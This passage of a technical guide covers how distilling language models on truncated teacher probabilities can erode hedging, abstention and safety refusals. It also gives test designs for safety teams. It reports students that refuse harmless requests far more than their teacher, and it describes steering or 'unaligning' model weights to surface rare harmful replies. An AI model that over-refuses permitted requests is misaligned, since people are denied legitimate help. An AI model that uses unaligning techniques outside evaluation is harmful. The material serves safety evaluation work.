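| "It" | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.06 | 0.017 | 0.063 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the software applies the temperature first, as it usually does. The result resembles a top-3 cut, but with "The" at 0.826 instead of 0.667. Low temperatures reduce the probabilities of rare tokens by the largest factor. In a distribution otherwise like this one, an opening word with a probability of one in 200 would appear in about one in 3,600 replies. The student's loss doesn't show that anything is missing, because it measures how well the student matches the text it was given.

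Filtering can remove the tail even when the sampling is unbiased. Suppose a teacher answers a hard question correctly 50 percent of the time, answers wrongly 30 percent, and says it doesn't know the other 20 percent. A developer who keeps only correct answers removes every "I don't know" along with the errors. The teacher is right 62.5 percent of the time when it answers, but the answers in the filtered text are always right. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the filter rejects the new abstentions too.

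Storing the teacher's probabilities alongside the filtered text would preserve some information about abstention. The target for the first word could still give 20 percent to "I", if "I" is in the retained set. But the filter removed every abstention, so the student would never train on what comes after "I" and might learn how often to begin an abstention without learning how to finish one.

### Abstention in models trained on a reasoner's text

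DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on text written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. The R1-Distill models are the best-known examples of text-only distillation, and several groups have tested whether they abstain when they should.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The paper compares two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the Llama and Qwen models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less. They also abstained less in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve.

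This fits the idea that filtered text teaches a model to answer everything, but other explanations are possible. The comparison is with the model before training, not with R1, so if R1 rarely abstains, its students may have copied it faithfully. Reinforcement learning can also cause a similar drop without a teacher. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, it had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, possibly because the training examples included few such questions.

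The benchmark used a smaller language model to classify each final answer as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time. It also counted caveats as abstention, so the benchmark partly measures hedging. With the reasoning included, the classifier detected more uncertainty there, although the final answers were still definite. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised the abstention rate, so training hadn't completely erased the behaviour.

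In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the ability was left by giving models maths problems with missing or contradictory information. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The columns show correct abstentions on two sets of such problems.

| Model | Harder problems (%) | Simpler word problems (%) |
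|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 30.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 47.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 82.3 |

The models often failed to abstain even when their internal activations indicated that a problem was unsolvable. By the end of the reasoning, simple classifiers trained on these activations could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80 percent accuracy. When Liu and colleagues monitored this signal and intervened during the reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on the harder problems rose from 16.9 to 60.9 percent without retraining. In some of the original failures, the model kept reasoning in circles until it hit the 10,000-token limit rather than giving a confident wrong answer.

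Qwen's developers used on-policy distillation for the Qwen3 family, but the two families in the table also differ in their starting models, data and other training. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on probabilities instead of text. Liu and colleagues didn't test the teachers or the original models, so we can't tell from the table what distillation changed.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention lagged behind accuracy on answerable questions by more in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Like AbstentionBench, this suggests that reasoning training in general contributes to the gap, whether or not it involves distillation.

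### Distillation that makes a model abstain more

Distillation can also make students abstain more often. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students on a reading task in which the passage doesn't always contain the answer. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to answer.

| Model or training loss | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
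|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.7 | 46.2 |
| Teacher | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Forward KL | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Reverse KL | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| Contrastive method | 71.6 | 73.0 |

With the standard losses, the Qwen students abstained correctly more often than their teacher, and the Llama students came within about a point of their teacher's rate. These results most likely differ from AbstentionBench's because the training data included unanswerable questions, so the students were trained on examples of when to decline.

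The contrastive method, which did best, uses only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. It adds a second, weaker teacher and raises the probability of tokens that are more probable under the strong teacher than under the student, and less probable under the weak teacher. A small k therefore doesn't prevent a student from learning to abstain. But these students already declined about half of the unanswerable questions, so the tokens they needed to abstain were probably already among their most probable. The result doesn't show what would happen to an abstention that the student gives once in 200 replies.

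Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, got a larger change from a single training example. They used self-distillation, but replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. The example was a question about the cost of a payphone call that left out the initial rate. After ten training steps, Qwen3-8B's success on unanswerable questions rose from 47.8 to 85.9 percent, across subjects that included history and graduate-level science. The original model scored 78.7 percent with the same instruction in its prompt. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 92.1 to 89.1 percent after training, and the trained model wrongly declined 2.6 percent of them.

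To check that the missing information was responsible, Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on the same payphone question with the initial rate restored. Its success rate on unanswerable questions was then 45.8 percent, compared with 47.0 percent before training and 86.1 percent after training on the incomplete version.

Training also made the models' token probabilities much more concentrated and cut the length of their reasoning on unanswerable questions by about half or more. Kim and colleagues saw similar changes in a model that had lost much of its expressed doubt. So a student with lower entropy than its teacher may abstain less or far more, depending on what the teacher was told. Li and Gu define their loss over the whole vocabulary, so it is unclear how well their method would work with a small k.

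### Refusal can change separately

Abstention results are weak evidence of whether a model will refuse harmful requests. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately focused on questions without a definite answer, not requests a model should decline on safety or policy grounds. Li and Gu report that their training preserved safety refusals even though abstention rose by 38 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. They found the change in the network was concentrated in a few directions, largely separate from those involved in refusing harmful requests.

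Even without truncation, distillation can also make a student more or less likely to refuse. As described earlier, Hugging Face's small model stopped refusing a harmless question because its teacher was more permissive, and the whole-reply loss made Strauss and colleagues' student refuse far more often than its teacher.

In text-only training, the choice of questions can also reduce refusals. A dataset made entirely of maths solutions contains no harmful requests or refusals, so training on it can weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse even without truncation, as in the fine-tuning studies that Rath cites. A drop in refusals could therefore come from the choice of questions, the sampling settings, the filter, or all three.

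### Smaller students that act as agents

Agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as finding, choosing and booking a flight. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how agents estimate their own chances of success. It concludes that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". Among the 120 papers in its core collection, it found none that checked a student's calibration on whole tasks using the steps the student itself had taken.

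Lin and colleagues give two reasons to expect a teacher's confidence to be unreliable for its student. The student makes different mistakes from its teacher, so it reaches situations where nobody has checked the teacher's confidence. It is also less able to recover from mistakes. After choosing the wrong flight, a teacher might still finish the task 80 percent of the time and a student only 50 percent. A student that has learned the teacher's confidence would then be overconfident by 30 percentage points. On-policy distillation might help, because the student trains on situations it actually reaches, but they found no test of this either.

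Small calibration errors can also compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the student's confidence is 97 percent, the ECE is only two points. Over 20 independent steps, however, the true chance of success is 36 percent, while multiplying the student's stated confidences gives 54 percent. Real steps aren't independent, as Lin and colleagues point out, so even a student that was perfectly calibrated at every step could misjudge its chance of completing the whole task.

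Zhang and colleagues' tool-use results don't fill this gap, because the researchers used a teacher and student of the same size and asked for confidence in an individual response, not in the outcome of a long task.

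## How a safety team can test a distilled model

A safety team can find missing hedges or refusals by comparing a finished student with its teacher, but it can't tell whether truncation removed them, because the student is usually also smaller and trained differently. To isolate the effect of truncation, the team has to train several students that differ only in the training target.

### Students that differ only in the target

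Suppose the team's recipe keeps the teacher's top 100 probabilities and leaves the student's softmax uncut. Six students would cover the main possibilities:

| The student learns from | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| The text alone | To see what happens without a teacher |
| The teacher's top 20 | To exaggerate any effect, at the limit OpenAI sets on its log-probabilities |
| The teacher's top 100 | To test the recipe in use |
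| The top 100 and a tail bucket | To see whether getting the tail's total right is enough |
| Tokens sampled from the teacher | To see whether individual tail tokens matter |
| The full vocabulary | To provide the reference |

If the recipe renormalises both models, the two top-k students should be trained the same way, because that loss treats the tail differently. Using two values of k helps identify the cause of an error. An error that is large at k = 20, smaller at k = 100 and absent with the full vocabulary probably comes from truncation.

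Everything else should be identical, including the starting weights, the order of the text, the number of steps and the weight on the cross-entropy term. The top-100 and full-vocabulary runs are also worth repeating with that weight at zero, because the term can hide much of the drift in tail mass.

The team doesn't need a separate cache for each target because, as Khanbayov and Kurban point out, one cache of the teacher's hidden states can serve several students. In their 200-step check, the loss computed from stored states equalled the loss from the live teacher at every step. Caching works only when the training text is fixed. In on-policy training, each student generates different text, so the teacher has to run live and the team should score all the students on one shared set of texts.

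Khanbayov and Kurban used six random seeds because six is the smallest number that can pass the usual 5 percent threshold on a test of whether every seed's difference points the same way. If truncation had no effect, a truncated student would be equally likely to score above or below its full-vocabulary partner in each seed. The chance that all n differences point the same way would then be 2/2ⁿ, which is 25 percent for three seeds, 6.3 percent for five and 3.1 percent for six. Shen and colleagues used three seeds, so they had to rely on the size of the effect compared with the spread between seeds (14.2 ± 2.1 percent unwanted tool calls against 3.7 ± 0.5).

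Training six students with six seeds each takes 36 runs, which is practical only with small models. Khanbayov and Kurban's whole study took about 294 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, with students of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Small models can be useful for testing top-token calibration, since Anshumann and colleagues got the same ECE at k = 12 from students of 300 million and 3 billion parameters. Rare refusals may depend more on model size, so the team should retrain at least the top-100 and full-vocabulary students at the size it plans to release.

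Before training, the team should sample the teacher's replies and sort the test prompts into those it nearly always refuses, those it refuses occasionally and those it almost never refuses. The team then needs fresh samples to estimate the teacher's refusal rates, because reusing the samples that selected the prompts can bias the estimates. For example, if the teacher refuses each of many prompts 0.2 percent of the time and the team keeps every prompt that produced at least one refusal in 100 samples, it will keep about 18 percent of them, with an average observed refusal rate of 1.1 percent. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would then seem to have lost about four-fifths of the teacher's refusals.

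For each prompt, the team should also record whether the teacher's refusal openers are among its top 100 tokens. If truncation is the cause, the top-100 student should differ from the full-vocabulary student mainly on prompts where the openers are outside the top 100. A similar difference on both kinds of prompt suggests another cause, although what the student learns on one prompt can spread to others.

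The team should run every test twice, once after distillation and once after all later tuning, and should tune every student on the same data. Tuning can restore a lost behaviour or remove one that survived distillation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training, for example, tends to reduce abstention. If the students differ after distillation but not after tuning, the team should check prompts that don't resemble the tuning data before concluding that the problem is gone.

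### What to measure at each token

The team can start with tail mass, the total probability each model assigns to tokens outside the teacher's top k, because measuring it takes little compute. This total can be right while the probabilities of individual tokens are wrong, so the team should also track the student's probabilities for a fixed list of hedge and refusal openers.

Full-vocabulary KL from teacher to student compares their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging it over all positions can hide errors where the teacher is uncertain, and Khanbayov and Kurban found almost all the damage at those positions in their on-policy runs. Splitting positions into ten groups by teacher entropy and averaging the KL within each group would show where the student differs most from the teacher.

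Entropy alone can't distinguish a student's confident mistakes from its confident correct predictions, because both have low entropy. *TIP* (2026), a study of which tokens matter in on-policy distillation, classifies positions by the student's entropy and its divergence from the teacher, and the divergence separates the two cases. Entropy is still useful for spotting a student that has become too certain overall. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), 18.5 percent of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8 percent of the student's. The paper attributes this drop to reverse KL, so a low share of high-entropy tokens isn't by itself evidence of truncation.

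The entropy result from Zucchet and Linderman gives another check. If the student's average entropy is clearly below its average cross-entropy with the teacher on the training data, the student is more certain than it would be after converged training with full forward KL. Truncation, reverse KL or unfinished training could each cause this difference.

ECE and the Brier score compare the student's confidence with the token that actually came next. Busbridge and colleagues add a version of ECE that compares the student's confidence with the teacher's. It groups positions by one model's confidence and averages the gap between the two models within each group. The result depends on which model's confidence defines the groups. For students trained on the full distribution, the mismatch appeared where the student was unsure when positions were grouped by the student's confidence, and where the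 teacher was most sure when they were grouped by the teacher's. A student that copies the teacher with random errors can produce both patterns, so the team should plot both groupings and compare each with the same plot for a student trained on the full distribution.

*Full-ECE* (2024) extends calibration from the top token to the whole vocabulary, because sampling can produce any token. This suits the question better than ordinary ECE, but rare tokens need a lot of data. Even 10,000 predictions of 0.1 percent should yield only about 10 occurrences, give or take 3. Errors can also cancel within a group of similar probabilities if a word fragment is too common and "Sorry" is too rare. Grouping hedge openers, refusal openers and other tokens separately would prevent most of this cancellation.

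Developers often fix a poor ECE by fitting a single temperature. The table shows what this does to a truncated student in the cleaning-products example. The student has learned to put a little probability on the fragment "re", which the teacher almost never uses there.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Student at temperature 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| "You" | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
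| "It" | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| "re" | about 0 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The top token's confidence is now exactly right, so this position adds nothing to the ECE. But "Sorry" still has less than a tenth of the probability the teacher gave it, and it ranks below the meaningless fragment "re". Changing the temperature doesn't reorder tokens, so no temperature would put "Sorry" above "re". *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows that some models remain miscalibrated even at the best possible temperature, chosen with access to the true probabilities. It also argues that expected KL describes calibration over all the outputs better than top-choice ECE does. The team should therefore compute KL and the opener probabilities again after fitting a temperature.

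### What to measure in the answers

The team can measure a student's confidence in an answer in at least two ways, and should record each separately. It can ask the student for a percentage, or it can sample the same question many times, group answers that mean the same thing, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models (those without instruction tuning) are well calibrated on this kind of measure across four sets of open-ended questions. A student distilled from a base model may therefore have a well-calibrated teacher to match.

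The useful test of hedging compares how often a model hedges on its wrong answers with how often it hedges on its right ones. Suppose a teacher answers 75 percent of questions correctly and hedges on 60 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Its overall hedging rate is 22.5 percent. A student with the same accuracy that hedges on 22.5 percent of both has the same overall rate, but its hedges don't help the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another equally accurate student might hedge on 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. It hedges half as often as the teacher, but its hedges are equally strong evidence that an answer is wrong.

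To test whether confidence is good enough to decide when to abstain, the team can rank the answers by confidence and keep only the top share. The share kept is the coverage, and the error rate among the kept answers is the risk. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model's accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy *a*, a perfect ranking has 100 percent accuracy up to a coverage of *a*, and *a/c* at any higher coverage *c*.

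The hundred answers in the ECE example from the first section, 74 of them right, give this result:

| Answers kept | Accuracy | Perfect ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (confidence 0.95) | 80.0% | 100% | 20.0 points |
| 90 (adding confidence 0.70) | 76.7% | 82.2% | 5.6 points |
| 100 (adding confidence 0.40) | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0 |

Changing the three confidences to their true accuracies (0.80, 0.70 and 0.50) would bring the ECE to zero but leave this table unchanged, because the groups would stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot found that, in practice, recalibration that only rescales confidence rarely changes the ranking, so it does little to close the gap. A truncated student with a poor ECE but a good ranking therefore needs only recalibration, while one with a poor ranking needs different training.

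Papers often summarise the whole curve by its area, but this favours models that are simply more accurate. A newer version, AUGRC, weights the curve by coverage to reduce a bias towards results at low coverage. For comparing students, the gap at two or three coverage levels that the team chose in advance is easier to interpret. Ambiguous questions and a weak model can also widen the gap, so the full-vocabulary student is again the right comparison.

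A test of explicit abstention needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, since a student that declines everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones. AbstentionBench is a reasonable starting point because it covers unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. But it counts caveats as abstentions, and its judge has a 12 percent error rate. If the judge mislabels abstentions and non-abstentions at the same rate, a true difference of 20 points between two students will appear as about 15. Results on questions about outdated information also depend on when a model's training data ends, so a student may do worse than its teacher for reasons unrelated to distillation. The team should report results for each dataset separately and have people check a sample of the judge's labels for each student.

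When a student still answers unanswerable questions, the team can train classifiers to identify those questions from the model's activations, as Liu and colleagues did. If the classifiers succeed, the student may have lost only the tendency to decline.

A team testing an agent should measure its confidence at several points in a task. Lin and colleagues measured calibration at checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps by four models, and found that pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A team should include that baseline, because a student whose confidence does no better has little useful calibration to lose.

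### How many samples a refusal rate needs

The team can estimate a refusal rate by sampling the same prompt repeatedly and scoring each whole response. The whole response matters because a decision can move from the first word to a later one, as it did in the tool-call study. The sampling settings should match those used in deployment. A second set of samples, at a temperature of 1 without filters, would show whether the student can still produce refusals that the deployment settings remove.

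If a student never refuses in n independent samples, the 95 percent upper limit on its refusal rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 300 samples, that is just under 1 percent. If the teacher refuses once in 200 replies, 300 samples without a refusal are too few to show that the student has lost this behaviour, and the team would need about 600.

Comparing two low rates is much harder than ruling one out. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent samples per model is about

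n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from 5 percent takes about 430 samples per model, 2 percent from 1 percent takes about 2,300, and 0.5 percent from 0.25 percent takes about 9,400. A student that stops refusing completely is therefore far easier to detect than one that refuses half as often as it should.

These figures assume independent samples, but repeated replies to one prompt resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is now the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same prompt. Suppose a student refuses 20 percent of the time on one prompt in ten and never on the rest. Its average refusal rate is 2 percent, and ρ is about 0.18.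 If the team takes 100 samples from each of 23 prompts, the 2,300 samples estimate that rate about as precisely as 120 independent samples would.

Treating related answers as independent gives error bars that are far too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. He recommends averaging the samples for each question, then computing the standard error across questions. When two models answer the same questions, he recommends using the difference between their scores on each question, which removes much of the variation due to question difficulty.

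Miller's formula for planning such a paired comparison shows how to divide the samples. In this example, the teacher is the model that refuses 20 percent of the time on a tenth of the prompts, and its student refuses 10 percent of the time on the same prompts, so their average refusal rates are again 2 and 1 percent.

| Samples per prompt | Prompts needed | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,033 | 2,033 |
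| 10 | 267 | 2,670 |
| 100 | 91 | 9,100 |
| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

Sampling 267 prompts ten times each takes only about 30 percent more replies than sampling 2,033 prompts once each. With fewer than 71 prompts, no number of samples is enough. The prompt counts in the bottom rows are optimistic, because only about nine of the 91 prompts would ever produce a refusal, and the formula's normal approximation is unreliable with so few. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of error bar, and a team studying rare refusals should use several times that.

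The team should also include a few paraphrases of each request and treat them as one group in the statistics. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary rewrites of a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

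Two students with the same average refusal rate can behave very differently. One might refuse every prompt 2 percent of the time, while another always refuses the same 2 percent of prompts. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. It also distinguishes a score on a fixed set of questions from an estimate for all similar questions. A safety team usually needs the estimate, which has wider error bars.

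The judge's errors can badly distort the estimate of a low refusal rate. If it mislabels 0.5 percent of ordinary replies as refusals, a student that never refuses will appear to refuse once in 200 replies. People can check every reply the judge flags, since there won't be many, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed refusals.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two students behave alike. With 2,300 independent samples each and rates near 1 and 2 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference extends about 0.7 percentage points either way. To claim that truncation did no harm, the team should decide beforehand how large a change it will accept and check that the whole interval falls within that limit. The team will also compare six students on many measures, so some differences will look significant by chance. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can correct for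 the number of comparisons, account for grouped prompts and calculate sample sizes.

### Rates too low for repeated sampling

Simple repeated sampling is enough to detect a refusal that the teacher gives once in 200 replies. Many more samples are needed to detect a failure in a student that should always refuse but complies once in 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a set used to test refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable token, each gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0 percent of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9 percent.

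This is strong evidence that testing one reply per prompt reveals little about rare failures, but the exact shares depend on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of the requests would have at least one reply marked harmful, even if the model were perfectly safe. Such errors affect an estimated failure rate per prompt less than a count of prompts with any failure.

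Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They made a version of the model that produces the rare reply more often, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sampled from that version. Each reply then counts according to how likely it was under the original model:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [p(x)/r(x)] h(x)

p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities of the whole reply x under the original and altered models, and h(x) is 1 if the rare behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model complies in 250 of 500 replies, and those 250 have an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. 500 replies sampled directly from the original model would probably include no compliant ones. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

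A team could alter the student in the other direction to estimate how often it gives rare refusals, though Angell and colleagues tested the method on harmful replies, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), not refusals. The method needs access to the student's weights. It will also tend to underestimate the refusal rate if the altered model words its refusals differently from the student, because it will seldom sample the refusals the student is most likely to give. If the deployed student uses top-p sampling, the team has to compute p(x) with that filter applied.

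Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method generates many replies at once, pausing at intervals to copy partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. For example, if one of 100 partial replies weighted 0.01 each begins "Unfortunately", the method could replace it with 50 copies weighted 0.0002 each and reduce the other 99 to 50 weighted 0.0198 each. If 40 of the copies go on to refuse and none of the other replies does, the estimated refusal rate is 40 × 0.0002, or 0.8 percent.

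The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the partial replies, but poor grouping makes it noisier. The team can reuse the same samples if it changes its definition of a refusal, which may not be possible with importance sampling. Copies share their opening words, so the 40 refusals aren't 40 independent observations, and a reliable error bar requires repeating the whole procedure.

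Other methods can estimate much lower rates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights to make rare events more common. In the settings that were easiest to verify, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

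*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a particular token will be a model's most probable next token across random inputs. This could help a team look for unknown prompts that trigger a failure, but it doesn't give a refusal rate for a known prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that methods that search for inputs producing a particular token often find none for the rarest tokens and return an estimate of exactly zero. With a truncated student, a team couldn't tell that zero from a lost behaviour. A team using any of these methods should first test it on the teacher, or on an event common enough to check by ordinary sampling.

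### When the team has only the finished student

A team that can't retrain the model can still run the answer and refusal tests, but its conclusions will depend on what else it has access to.

| Also available | What the team can learn | What it still can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Whether the student is calibrated, abstains and refuses acceptably | Distillation from everything else in its history |
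| The model the student started from | What changed during training | The teacher, the text, truncation and later tuning |
| Replies from the teacher | Which behaviours the student failed to copy | Truncation from student size, training text and the choice of loss |
| The teacher's weights | Tail mass, KL and opener probabilities | The same causes, though some patterns become more suggestive |

If the team has the teacher's weights, it can plot the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's against each token's rank in the teacher's list. If distillation truncated only the teacher's probabilities, at k = 100, the ratio should be slightly above one up to rank 100 and drop sharply after it. A student that is just too small would more likely show a gradual change. This prediction follows from the loss, but nobody seems to have tested it on a finished model, and later tuning could blur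 the drop.

The team can also force the student's opening and see how it continues. Shen and colleagues made their student begin with either a tool call or ordinary text on the same prompts. On prompts meant for the tool teacher, the student's text diverged from what the teacher would have written about 27 times as much after the wrong opening as after the right one. On the other prompts, it diverged 2.7 times as much. To test refusals, the team would start the reply with "Sorry" and let the student finish. If the student completes a sensible refusal, it has kept the ability to refuse and lost only the tendency to begin a refusal. If it apologises and then answers anyway, the damage goes beyond the first token.

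If the developer can supply the starting model, a short experiment would provide better evidence than any of these checks. It would compare a student trained with the production value of k to one trained on the full vocabulary. A few hundred steps can reveal drift in tail mass but may miss a bias that builds up slowly.

### From a pattern of results to a likely cause

The table is for a team that has trained the matched students. It includes excess refusals because refusals can fall on one set of prompts and rise on another, leaving the average unchanged.

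| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence grows as k falls, and rare refusals disappear where their openers fall outside the top k | The loss cuts the teacher but not the student | Use sampled targets or the full vocabulary |
| Tail mass grows as k falls, the top token gets too little probability, and fragments become more common | The loss renormalises both models over the teacher's tokens | Add a tail bucket, then check individual openers |
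| ECE and total tail mass are right, but rare refusals are not | The target fixes the tail's total and not its contents | Use sampled targets or the full vocabulary |
| Rare refusals also disappear in the full-vocabulary student | The student is too small, reverse KL neglects the tail, or the text lacks refusals | Change the student's size, the direction of KL and the text one at a time |
| Every distilled student has low entropy and high stated confidence | Reverse KL, or a teacher that has seen the answers | Try forward KL, or remove the answers from the teacher's prompt |
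| All the students are overconfident, and so is the teacher | The teacher | Recalibrate the teacher before distilling |
| Harmless requests get too many refusals, but not from the full-vocabulary student | Truncation removed the correction for an opener the student overuses | Add the student's top k to the teacher's |
| Harmless requests get too many refusals from the full-vocabulary student too | The text, or a loss computed over whole replies | Add harmless requests, or use a token-by-token loss |
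| The student still ranks prompts correctly by how much they call for refusal, but refuses too often or too rarely | The threshold moved | Adjust the opener's logit on validation prompts, then recheck whole replies |
| Refusals disappear only at the deployment settings | Temperature or top-p filtering | Change the settings and leave the training alone |
| The students match after distillation and all get worse after tuning | The tuning data | Add examples of abstention and refusal to it |

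More than one row can apply, for example when reverse KL and renormalisation change entropy in opposite directions. If the team suspects truncation, the most convincing check is to repeat the tool-call study's restoration experiment, including its placebo, with refusal openers. The team should count both needed and unwanted refusals in the same run, because the repair in that study reduced needed calls as well as unwanted ones.
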